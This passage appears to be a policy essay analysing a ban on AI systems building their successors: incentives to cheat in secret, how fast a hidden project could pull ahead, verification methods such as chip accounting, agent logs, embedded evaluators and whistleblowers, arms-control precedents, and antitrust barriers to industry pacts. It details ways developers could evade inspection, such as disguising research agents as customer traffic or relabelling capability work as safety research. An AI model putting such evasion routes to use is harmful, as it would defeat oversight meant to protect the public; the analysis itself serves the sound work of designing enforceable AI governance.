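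These conditions assume that the punishment always comes, which is reasonable for many industries. A cigarette company could not have gained much by secretly breaking the advertising ban, because a commercial works only if people see it, and the other companies could have gone back on the air within weeks. But an AI developer gains most from a breach while nobody knows about it. If its AI systems improve themselves quickly enough, its rivals may discover the breach too late to catch up.

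Suppose that each period of secret racing gives A a 20% chance of an unassailable lead, after which A keeps getting 7 whatever B does. The chance of this happening within four periods is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. After those four periods, A can expect 0.59 × 7 + 0.41 × 1 = 4.5 per period, which is more than the 4 it would get by complying, so A would gain by breaking the ban however much it valued future payoffs.

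| Periods before detection | *w* needed if the punishment always comes | Chance that the lead is unassailable by then | *w* needed given that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 49% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 59% | No *w* is high enough |

Once the chance passes 50%, the threat of a renewed race no longer deters a developer from breaking the ban. The prospect also gives developers more to fear, because one that complies alone may be stuck with its −3 permanently.

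Another reason secrecy makes a lead harder to close is that followers learn from what leaders release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. A developer that hid its best models would deny its rivals much of that help.

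Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). This could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. If he is right, a few months of undetected racing could be decisive.

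### How fast a secret project could pull away

The objection depends on the 20% chance per period of an unassailable lead. If the chance is 10%, a *w* of 0.93 is enough to deter A even when detection takes four periods, and if it is 5%, a *w* of 0.89 is enough. A reply therefore only has to show that gaining such a lead would usually take longer than detection.

One reply is that AI research may not be able to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. More capable AI finds better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

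- **The return to research**, meaning how much faster algorithms improve as research effort grows. The paper puts it at about 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms**, about 6.5 on the paper's scale.
- **The response of research effort to more capable AI**, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

The third number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Even if productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's employees estimated, the gain was about 9% per point, which was not yet enough for the loop to sustain itself.

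The margin is thin, though. The return to research is 1 because the calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold, which would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average, and the recent figure would be 17% if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

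A developer could gain a large lead without such an acceleration. The earlier calculation from METR's figures did not assume one, and in it a developer that kept using AI for research finished the year nearly five months ahead of one that stopped. Rivals could overcome a five-month lead in earlier stages of the competition, and they may still be able to.

Physical limits would further slow a developer that broke the ban. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Some improvements also run out. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, so AI might bring a burst of progress that stops when it reaches the parts of the work it can't improve.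 There is also evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs, so a secret project that couldn't expand its training compute would gain less from them.

Training also takes time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that to halve the time between generations, a developer must halve the retraining time as well as the research time. It could halve the retraining time by using a twofold gain in training efficiency to finish sooner rather than to build a smarter model. Retraining would therefore slow the acceleration but not stop it.

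Another reply is that a secret project has to be smaller than an open one. This sets it back less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, in line with figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, a model trained with half the usual compute is only about three months behind, and one trained with a tenth is about 11 months behind. A project would struggle to overtake anyone quickly if it had to give up nine tenths of its usual chips, but not if it gave up half.

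A ban on AI systems building their successors might not force a cheating developer to hide its training runs. If the ban still allows developers to train large models designed by people, the cheat could secretly have AI systems do the research and then use the results in an open, lawful training run. It would need to hide only how it got the ideas and the computing power its AI systems used for the research. The reply that a secret project would have to be smaller is much stronger against a developer that must hide a whole data centre.

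Theft might also shorten the lead of a developer that secretly broke the ban. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano warned that if developers built very powerful systems and delayed deploying them, there was a good chance that someone would steal the systems or the techniques behind them. He meant this as a danger, but a developer that expected such theft would gain less by breaking the ban.

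Researchers still disagree about how close the loop is. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes both sides. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November assessment is evidence against the last claim, at least at Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that AI research resembles mathematics, where within about three years AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving one of the field's most famous open problems in 88 hours.

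The comparison with mathematics is weakest where nobody can check an answer quickly. A forecasting model in ronbodkin (2026), *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of research judgment: whether a small experiment will work at scale, which a developer can test, and whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to test. If AI improves equally fast at both, the forecasting model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, which suggests that nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of a decisive lead.

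### Whether a milder rule tempts less

A developer would gain less by breaking Amodei's waiting period than by breaking a ban, because every developer could use its new models for research after 60 to 90 days anyway. But the waiting period might also do little to delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

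The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay is still about twice as long as the wait, presumably because a weaker assistant slows work on each generation of models and these slowdowns add up. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before the most critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

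The result depends on a takeoff model whose median forecast for AI that beats experts is July 2027. *AI Takeoff* uses a variant of the same model, in which changing one assumption moved the date by almost five times as much as the 60-day wait did. A slower takeoff would also change the effect of the wait, but it is hard to say in which direction. The wait would delay more generations, but a model 60 days old would also be closer to the newest one.

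The simulation measures the delay to the whole field, not what one firm gains by cheating. The two would match only if all developers started from the same point and learned nothing from one another. In that case, a firm that ignored a 60-day wait would reach superintelligence about four months before rivals that complied. In practice, rivals would learn something from its releases and follow sooner. The firm might also gain little from the extra weeks if its next model took several months to train.

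The invented model can represent a milder rule by shrinking the ban's effects. Suppose the rule achieves a quarter of what the full ban does. Mutual compliance is then worth 1.75 instead of 4, compared with 1 in an open race. If the cheat's advantage shrinks in proportion, racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 7. The temptation to cheat falls from 3 to 0.75, so an expected penalty just above 0.75 would deter a breach. But without a penalty, developers need as much patience as before to keep complying, because (2.5 − 1.75)/(2.5 − 1) is still 0.5. They also have less reason to accept inspections, since the rule is worth only 0.75 to each of them.

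A milder rule's advantage over the full ban is greater if a decisive lead is possible. A developer that cheats and gets a few weeks ahead is less likely to turn that into a decisive lead than one whose rivals have given up AI research altogether. If the milder rule cuts the chance of a decisive lead from 20% to 5% per period, the threat of a renewed race deters cheating when detection takes four periods, although it failed completely under the full ban.

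Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks such a rule falls far short of what is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group has discussed a stricter wait, in which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. This would slow the field more, but a developer that broke the rule would also have research assistants nine months newer than anyone else's. If Lifland is right about how much time safety requires, the rules that are easiest to keep would not provide enough time.

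### Breaking the ban by interpretation

A developer can also do what a ban was meant to prevent while claiming that the wording allows it. This is harder to deter than plain cheating because the expected penalty depends on whether anyone can prove a breach. If B sees what A is doing after one period but needs three more to convince a regulator, and keeps complying in the meantime, the effect is the same as if detection took four periods, and the *w* needed to deter A rises from 0.5 to 0.84.

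Human approval can become a formality even when nobody intends to cheat. If AI systems propose 200 changes a day, a supervisor who works eight hours has less than two and a half minutes for each. Some research already runs for long stretches without people. Anthropic said in October, according to Business Standard, that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. If a developer improved its training methods in the same way, the person who chose the goal and accepted the final result could say that a human had approved the work. Whether that would satisfy the ban depends on how the ban defines approval.

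Capability work can also pass as safety research, which Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety research. Even an honest developer would find it hard to separate the two. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It is a standard way to make models behave as people want, and it also made ChatGPT possible.

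Loose readings of the ban spread because developers fear that their rivals are already using them. A developer that reads the ban strictly while its rivals read it loosely is in the same position as one that complies alone. It may therefore copy the loosest reading it thinks its rivals have adopted, even if it would prefer everyone to keep to the strict one.

Tighter drafting would make the ban harder to evade. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor and use that version only for safety testing until a set waiting period ends. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty. The rule would cover any model "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, so someone would still have to judge what counts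 as substantial. An exemption for safety testing is also much narrower than one for safety research. The narrower exemption leaves less room for relabelling, but it would keep the newest models from helping with the safety work that the wait is supposed to make time for.

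## Detecting a breach

The size of the penalty a ban needs depends on the chance of detecting a breach. That chance depends on verification, in which other parties or an inspector gather evidence that developers are keeping an agreement. A ban on AI systems building their successors would be unusually hard to verify, because an inspector would need to know how a company did its research as well as what it built.

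### What an inspector would have to establish

If the ban allowed AI systems to assist with research but not to lead it, an inspector trying to prove a breach would have to show which model did the research, how much people directed it, and whether the result went into a successor.

Even identifying the model requires some trust in the developer. The Indian Express reported that METR studied unreleased Claude models under names such as "Model 2" and understood that Anthropic used other names internally. An inspector who found a name in a log could not be sure which model it referred to. If developers had to file a digital fingerprint of every model, an inspector could use the fingerprints to check the name against the files on the company's computers.

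Human direction is a matter of degree, and even people who see the same evidence can disagree about it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law had set its limit at that threshold, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic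 had broken it.

Asking staff would not settle whether a developer had broken the ban. In May METR (2026) examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Tests of the models may also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

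An AI system's contribution to its successor may leave no trace. A research result can be a few lines of code, or an idea that a person remembers and types in again. OpenAI has said that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, but an outsider could not have learned this by examining the models.

Arms inspectors usually look for physical objects, such as missile factories and launch sites. They could look for a large training run in a similar way, because it needs thousands of chips for months. AI-led research is harder to detect because it happens inside a company's offices and data centres, where it looks much like the AI-assisted research that the ban allows. It can also run on the computers the company uses to answer customers' questions.

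The wording of the ban affects how much an inspector has to prove. Under a waiting period, the inspector does not have to prove how much humans directed the work, because nobody may use the new model for research on successors until the wait ends. The inspector does not have to prove this under a ban on all AI help either, although a researcher could still get help from a rival's public chatbot on a home computer.

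### Accounting for chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, and that these have the properties the rules require. They must also check that the developer has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

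The working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent sources of evidence, or "layers". For a ban on AI-led research, they have different blind spots:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What code and models each chip ran | Inspectors may not be able to trust the chips' suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
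| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Research agents and customers may use the same model |
| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Computing that the developer did not declare | They do not show who directed the work |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a project and the part people played in it | The people involved may be few and loyal |
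| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence services | Hidden data centres and private communications | Other parties can't easily check the evidence |

Inspectors use power sensors to measure how much power a data centre draws, and from that they estimate how much computing it did. They repeat a sample of the declared work on a small set of computers that both sides trust, to check that it needed as much computing as the developer said. If the declared work adds up to less than the estimated total, the developer has left something out.

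Accounting for a developer's chips would probably expose a large secret training run, but it would do much less to catch a developer that mislabels its work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and tells inspectors that 70,000 of them serve customers. If 5,000 of those 70,000 run research agents instead, the total still matches. The agents use the same model as the customers, so the code and power use may look the same too. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would have to read the requests that people and programs send to the model, and most of that text belongs to customers.

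Other proposals also focus on size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on the computing used in pretraining. It describes a better rule, which would allow development only after international approval of the safety argument, but treats the limits as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too immature to define how that rule would work. Limits on size do not show whether people or AI systems did the research. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about their own methods, which can confirm that a developer followed a technical rule but not that the rule achieves its purpose.

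Most of the equipment for detecting a breach is not ready. In 2024 *Verification methods for international AI agreements* called for exercises in which testers would try to defeat a verification system. A year later Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. They expect developers to be able to get round the chip features and external devices until research on them makes substantial progress. The layers of verification that rely on people could start much sooner.

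Chip accounting would still help against a cheating developer that needs more computing power than it can hide within its customers' usage. It would also make the successor's training run visible, which would give inspectors a reason to ask where the new methods came from.

### Logs and embedded evaluators

The logs that AI agents leave as they work are probably the best evidence of who directed a piece of research. A complete log contains the instructions a person gave, the experiments an agent ran, the code it wrote and the points where someone approved the next step. An inspector could use it to trace the research from the first instruction to the code that trained the next model.

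The developer writes and stores the logs, so it could withhold some of them or route the important work through accounts that inspectors do not know about. Even an accurate log records only that a supervisor approved a change, not whether the supervisor understood it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of what a cooperative company can show. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz reproduced, METR saw the amount of code by team, spending on AI agents over time, internal documents about autonomous research, and figures for training compute. Its interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic sometimes withheld information that it thought too sensitive to share. METR wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Even with this access, METR could say only that AI was probably responsible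 for most of the acceleration, and a court would want more exact evidence before punishing anyone.

Anthropic has since allowed closer inspection. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

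Two of those exclusions would matter a great deal under a ban. Without customer data, evaluators could not easily find research agents that a company had disguised as customers. Without seeing the architecture, they would struggle to tell whether the next model used a design that an AI system had proposed.

OpenAI's arrangements are looser. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm. The restriction sensibly guards against publishing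 gossip, but it would seriously weaken an inspection system, because a company breaking the ban would refuse to confirm any statement that revealed the breach.

Both companies also chose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement. The evaluators assess risk at a company that has at least some wish to convince them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to commit serious sabotage. METR said afterwards that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. Inspectors under a ban would have to plan for developers trying to game their inspections.

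The law could fix some of this. Common Dreams reported that Amodei's proposals for legislation include embedded evaluators, and a statute could let a regulator choose them and forbid the company from removing them. The statute would also have to specify what the evaluators check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A ban would answer part of this objection if it required every developer to sign a specific statement that evaluators could try to disprove, for example that no model trained after a given date had proposed any change to its successor's training code.

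### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

People who work on a secret project know things that sensors cannot measure, such as what the project is for and whether the human supervisor does anything. A whistleblower programme also needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow programmes in which staff report privately to an inspector, which would keep trade secrets from becoming public.

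Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a breach if more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 64% if 50 people know, but 10% if five do. This is a particular problem for a ban on automated research, because a project that needs fewer human researchers has fewer potential witnesses. Inspectors could therefore rely less on whistleblowers as a developer got closer to full recursive self-improvement.

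An inspector could compensate by requiring many people to take part. If the law required a certain number of named researchers to understand and sign off on each major change to a training method, a developer could cheat only by involving them or forging their signatures, and either would create witnesses.

A government can use its intelligence services without anyone's consent, and they may find a data centre that a foreign developer never declared. But they can rarely publish their evidence without exposing how they got it, so other countries may not believe an accusation. A government that spied on its own companies to enforce a ban would also raise questions about abuse.

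### Judging by results

An inspector who cannot see how a company does its research might look at how fast its models improve. If a developer has supposedly given up AI-led research but its models keep improving at the old pace, the inspector has reason to investigate.

Detecting a breach would need a measure that works for every company. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues for perplexity, on which OpenAI would partly base its proposed limits. The better a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, the lower its perplexity. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct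 next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

Pachocki would keep a limit in place until people have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but, like Altman and Brockman, does not say where the first limit should be.

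He acknowledges four difficulties:

- Developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible. As models approach it, small improvements in the score may represent large gains in intelligence.

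The most immediate problem is comparing companies. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI measured the published scores on its own internal code, which rivals can't use to test their models unless OpenAI shares it. Pachocki thinks that companies could find a fair method if they were willing to be open. An inspector might, for instance, keep a secret collection of new text and run every company's models on it. Even then, the scores would need some correction for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and a company whose training data happened to resemble the test would look better than it was.

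Leaving out later training is probably worse. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from other parts of the process. An inspector who watched only perplexity would have concluded that the company had made little progress.

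An inspector also can't tell from perplexity how a company achieved a gain. Pachocki recommends the measure partly because it would apply however much of the research AI had done. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to automation. If a ban had been in force, an inspector who took the sudden improvement as proof of a breach would have misjudged its main cause. It would still have been quite useful as a reason to look more closely at the company's logs.

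### How much detection is enough

No single source of evidence is likely to catch most breaches quickly, but modest chances of detection accumulate. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance per quarter of detecting an ongoing breach. The chance that they miss it for a whole year is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so they catch 76% of breaches that last a year. In the model of developers A and B, a penalty of about 4 would then deter a developer whose rival complies, compared with 12 when the chance of detection is 25%.

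Six independent sources of evidence, each with a 6% chance of detecting a breach in a given quarter, would together have about a 30% chance. Real sources are less independent. For example, a project with five loyal employees would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The chances in successive quarters may not be independent either. If inspectors can recognise only 30% of the ways to cheat, they will catch those in the first quarter and no others later.

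Delay in detection also matters, because a breach has an even chance of lasting about six months before anyone notices. In the earlier case, a secret racer has a 20% chance per quarter of gaining an unassailable lead. With a 30% chance of detection per quarter, the racer has a 45% chance of gaining that lead before inspectors catch it. If detection leads only to a renewed race, that threat deters only a very patient developer, one that values payoffs a year from now at 85% or more of today's. If the chance of detection is 25% a quarter or less, the threat doesn't deter even the most patient developer.

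Inspectors will also accuse innocent developers. Suppose five compliant developers each face a 5% chance per year of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms in a given year is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so in 23% of years inspectors accuse at least one innocent developer. If the others respond to an accusation by racing, the ban is more likely than not to collapse within three years, even if nobody cheats.

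When breaches are rare, a large share of accusations will be false. If one developer in twenty breaks the ban in a given year, and inspectors catch 76% of violators and wrongly accuse 5% of other developers, only 44% of accusations are correct. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false accusations but let more real breaches through.

A second inspection helps more. Suppose different people look more closely after each alarm, and they confirm one false alarm in ten and nine real breaches in ten. The yearly chance of a false finding against at least one of the five developers falls from 23% to about 2.5%, while the share of year-long breaches that inspectors prove falls only from 76% to 68%. The suspected developer would have to accept the second inspection, and the others would have to keep complying in the meantime.

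### Two arms-control treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no provision for inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a very large weapons programme. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian work on medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, after the programme had been running for about fifteen years.

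The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and visited declared sites at short notice. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Americans also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that, inside its canister, was hard to tell from the banned SS-20. They could measure what came out and X-ray some of it.

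The contrast suggests that inspection can make a large difference, but the inspectors had a much easier job under the INF Treaty because missiles are large and countable and only two countries had to agree. A laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon with much the same equipment, so inspectors of biological work have to judge its purpose. AI research is closer to biology in this respect. Votkinsk shows that inspectors can sometimes tell a banned product from a permitted one that resembles it, provided that everything has to pass through one gate. The closest equivalent in AI is perhaps the start of a large training run, when an inspector could require a developer to explain where each new method came from.

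The INF Treaty also shows what can happen after inspections end. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the negotiations failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The United States argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk.

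### When inspection exposes too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to be sure the rival is complying. But what it sees may also help it attack or outdo the rival. If any inspection thorough enough to provide that assurance would reveal more than the inspected state can safely allow, the two cannot reach an agreement, even if both would gain from restraint.

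To find out whether an AI system's idea went into the next model, an inspector has to see the idea. The main danger of this disclosure for AI developers is that rivals will copy them. METR ran into this difficulty in its assessment, and McCandlish conceded that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat reported.

The model of A and B can show when the problem rules out a ban. An effective ban is worth 3 to each developer. Suppose that a developer would suffer harm *S* if it revealed everything, and that both the harm and the chance of detection rise in proportion to how much it reveals. If the penalty is 10, the chance of detection must be above 30% to deter a developer whose rival complies. When *S* is 8, revealing enough to reach 30% does each developer 2.4 of harm, so the ban is still worth having. When *S* is 12, the harm is 3.6, and both would rather race.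 Under these assumptions, inspection can work only if *S* is smaller than the penalty.

*S* is probably larger for a leader than for a follower, because the leader has more to copy. *S* also depends on who inspects. If A's employees inspected B, they would learn where B stood as well as how it worked, and that knowledge can make a race more dangerous if the ban later fails. An independent inspector avoids much of this as long as it can keep secrets. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

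Technology could also lower *S*. In several schemes that Baker and colleagues describe, a secured computer would analyse a developer's records confidentially, so inspectors would not need to see the models, data or code themselves. This works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a model with a given fingerprint ran on a research cluster before its waiting period ended. It is much less suited to a ban on AI-led research, because someone has to read the records and judge how much of the thinking people did.

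## Punishing a breach: industry pacts and national law

Proof that a developer has broken the ban deters nobody unless a penalty follows. Within one country, developers could penalize one another under a pact, or a government could penalize them under a statute. The penalty must exceed what the developer gains by cheating and take effect before the developer's lead is secure, and developers must believe it will be imposed.

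### A pact without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment for problems such as biological threats and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

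Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies no common auditor or single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord's four layers of checks leave companies free to use AI to build its successors. A signatory could hand all its research to AI systems and still comply, as long as it monitored them.

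The accord has no penalty, so it cannot deter a developer that gains by racing. It could still help in an assurance game, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly, and outside audits might give each of them some reason to trust the others. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

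Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more demanding pact in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify its rivals, which would pause related work too. All of them would resume once adequate precautions were in place. A developer that reported a bad result would not fall behind, so it would have less reason to hide one. The paper describes four versions of the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and a legal duty. Only the legal duty would let the state punish a developer that failed to pause. Competition law is a serious obstacle to the other three, according to the paper.

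### Why a joint promise to slow down may be illegal

Companies could write a penalty into a pact, such as a deposit that each leaves with a trustee and loses if an inspector proves a breach. Schelling's house buyer would similarly lose his bet if he paid more than his limit. Forfeited deposits should go to a third party, because rivals who stood to receive the money would have a reason to make false accusations. But a contract that fines competitors for developing products too quickly looks very much like a cartel.

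Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a joint slowdown could count as a limit on output. It says that a court would view a collective promise to slow AI development very differently from a joint investment in safety research that let each company set its own timetable. But such an investment would leave each company free to race.

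Lawyers disagree about how strong an antitrust case against an agreed slowdown would be. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing common safety procedures and treated any delay as a by-product.

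Four AI developers already face a lawsuit claiming that they coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Scripps News reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) on 21 September, nine days after Amodei called for a slower pace. If a company publicly offers to slow down on the condition that others do too, a plaintiff may present even that offer as evidence of collusion.

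European law raises the same problem. Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that coordinating the pace of development could breach Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, particularly if it restricts innovation or disadvantages newcomers. He thinks companies could discuss common safety standards if they were careful not to obstruct new entrants. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on technology for reducing emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI pact would differ in that developers would be holding back something they think endangers the public, not a feature that protects it. But the EU's antitrust chief seems unlikely to welcome a slowdown, given the view reported in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) that competition itself makes AI safer.

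### Exemptions and guidance

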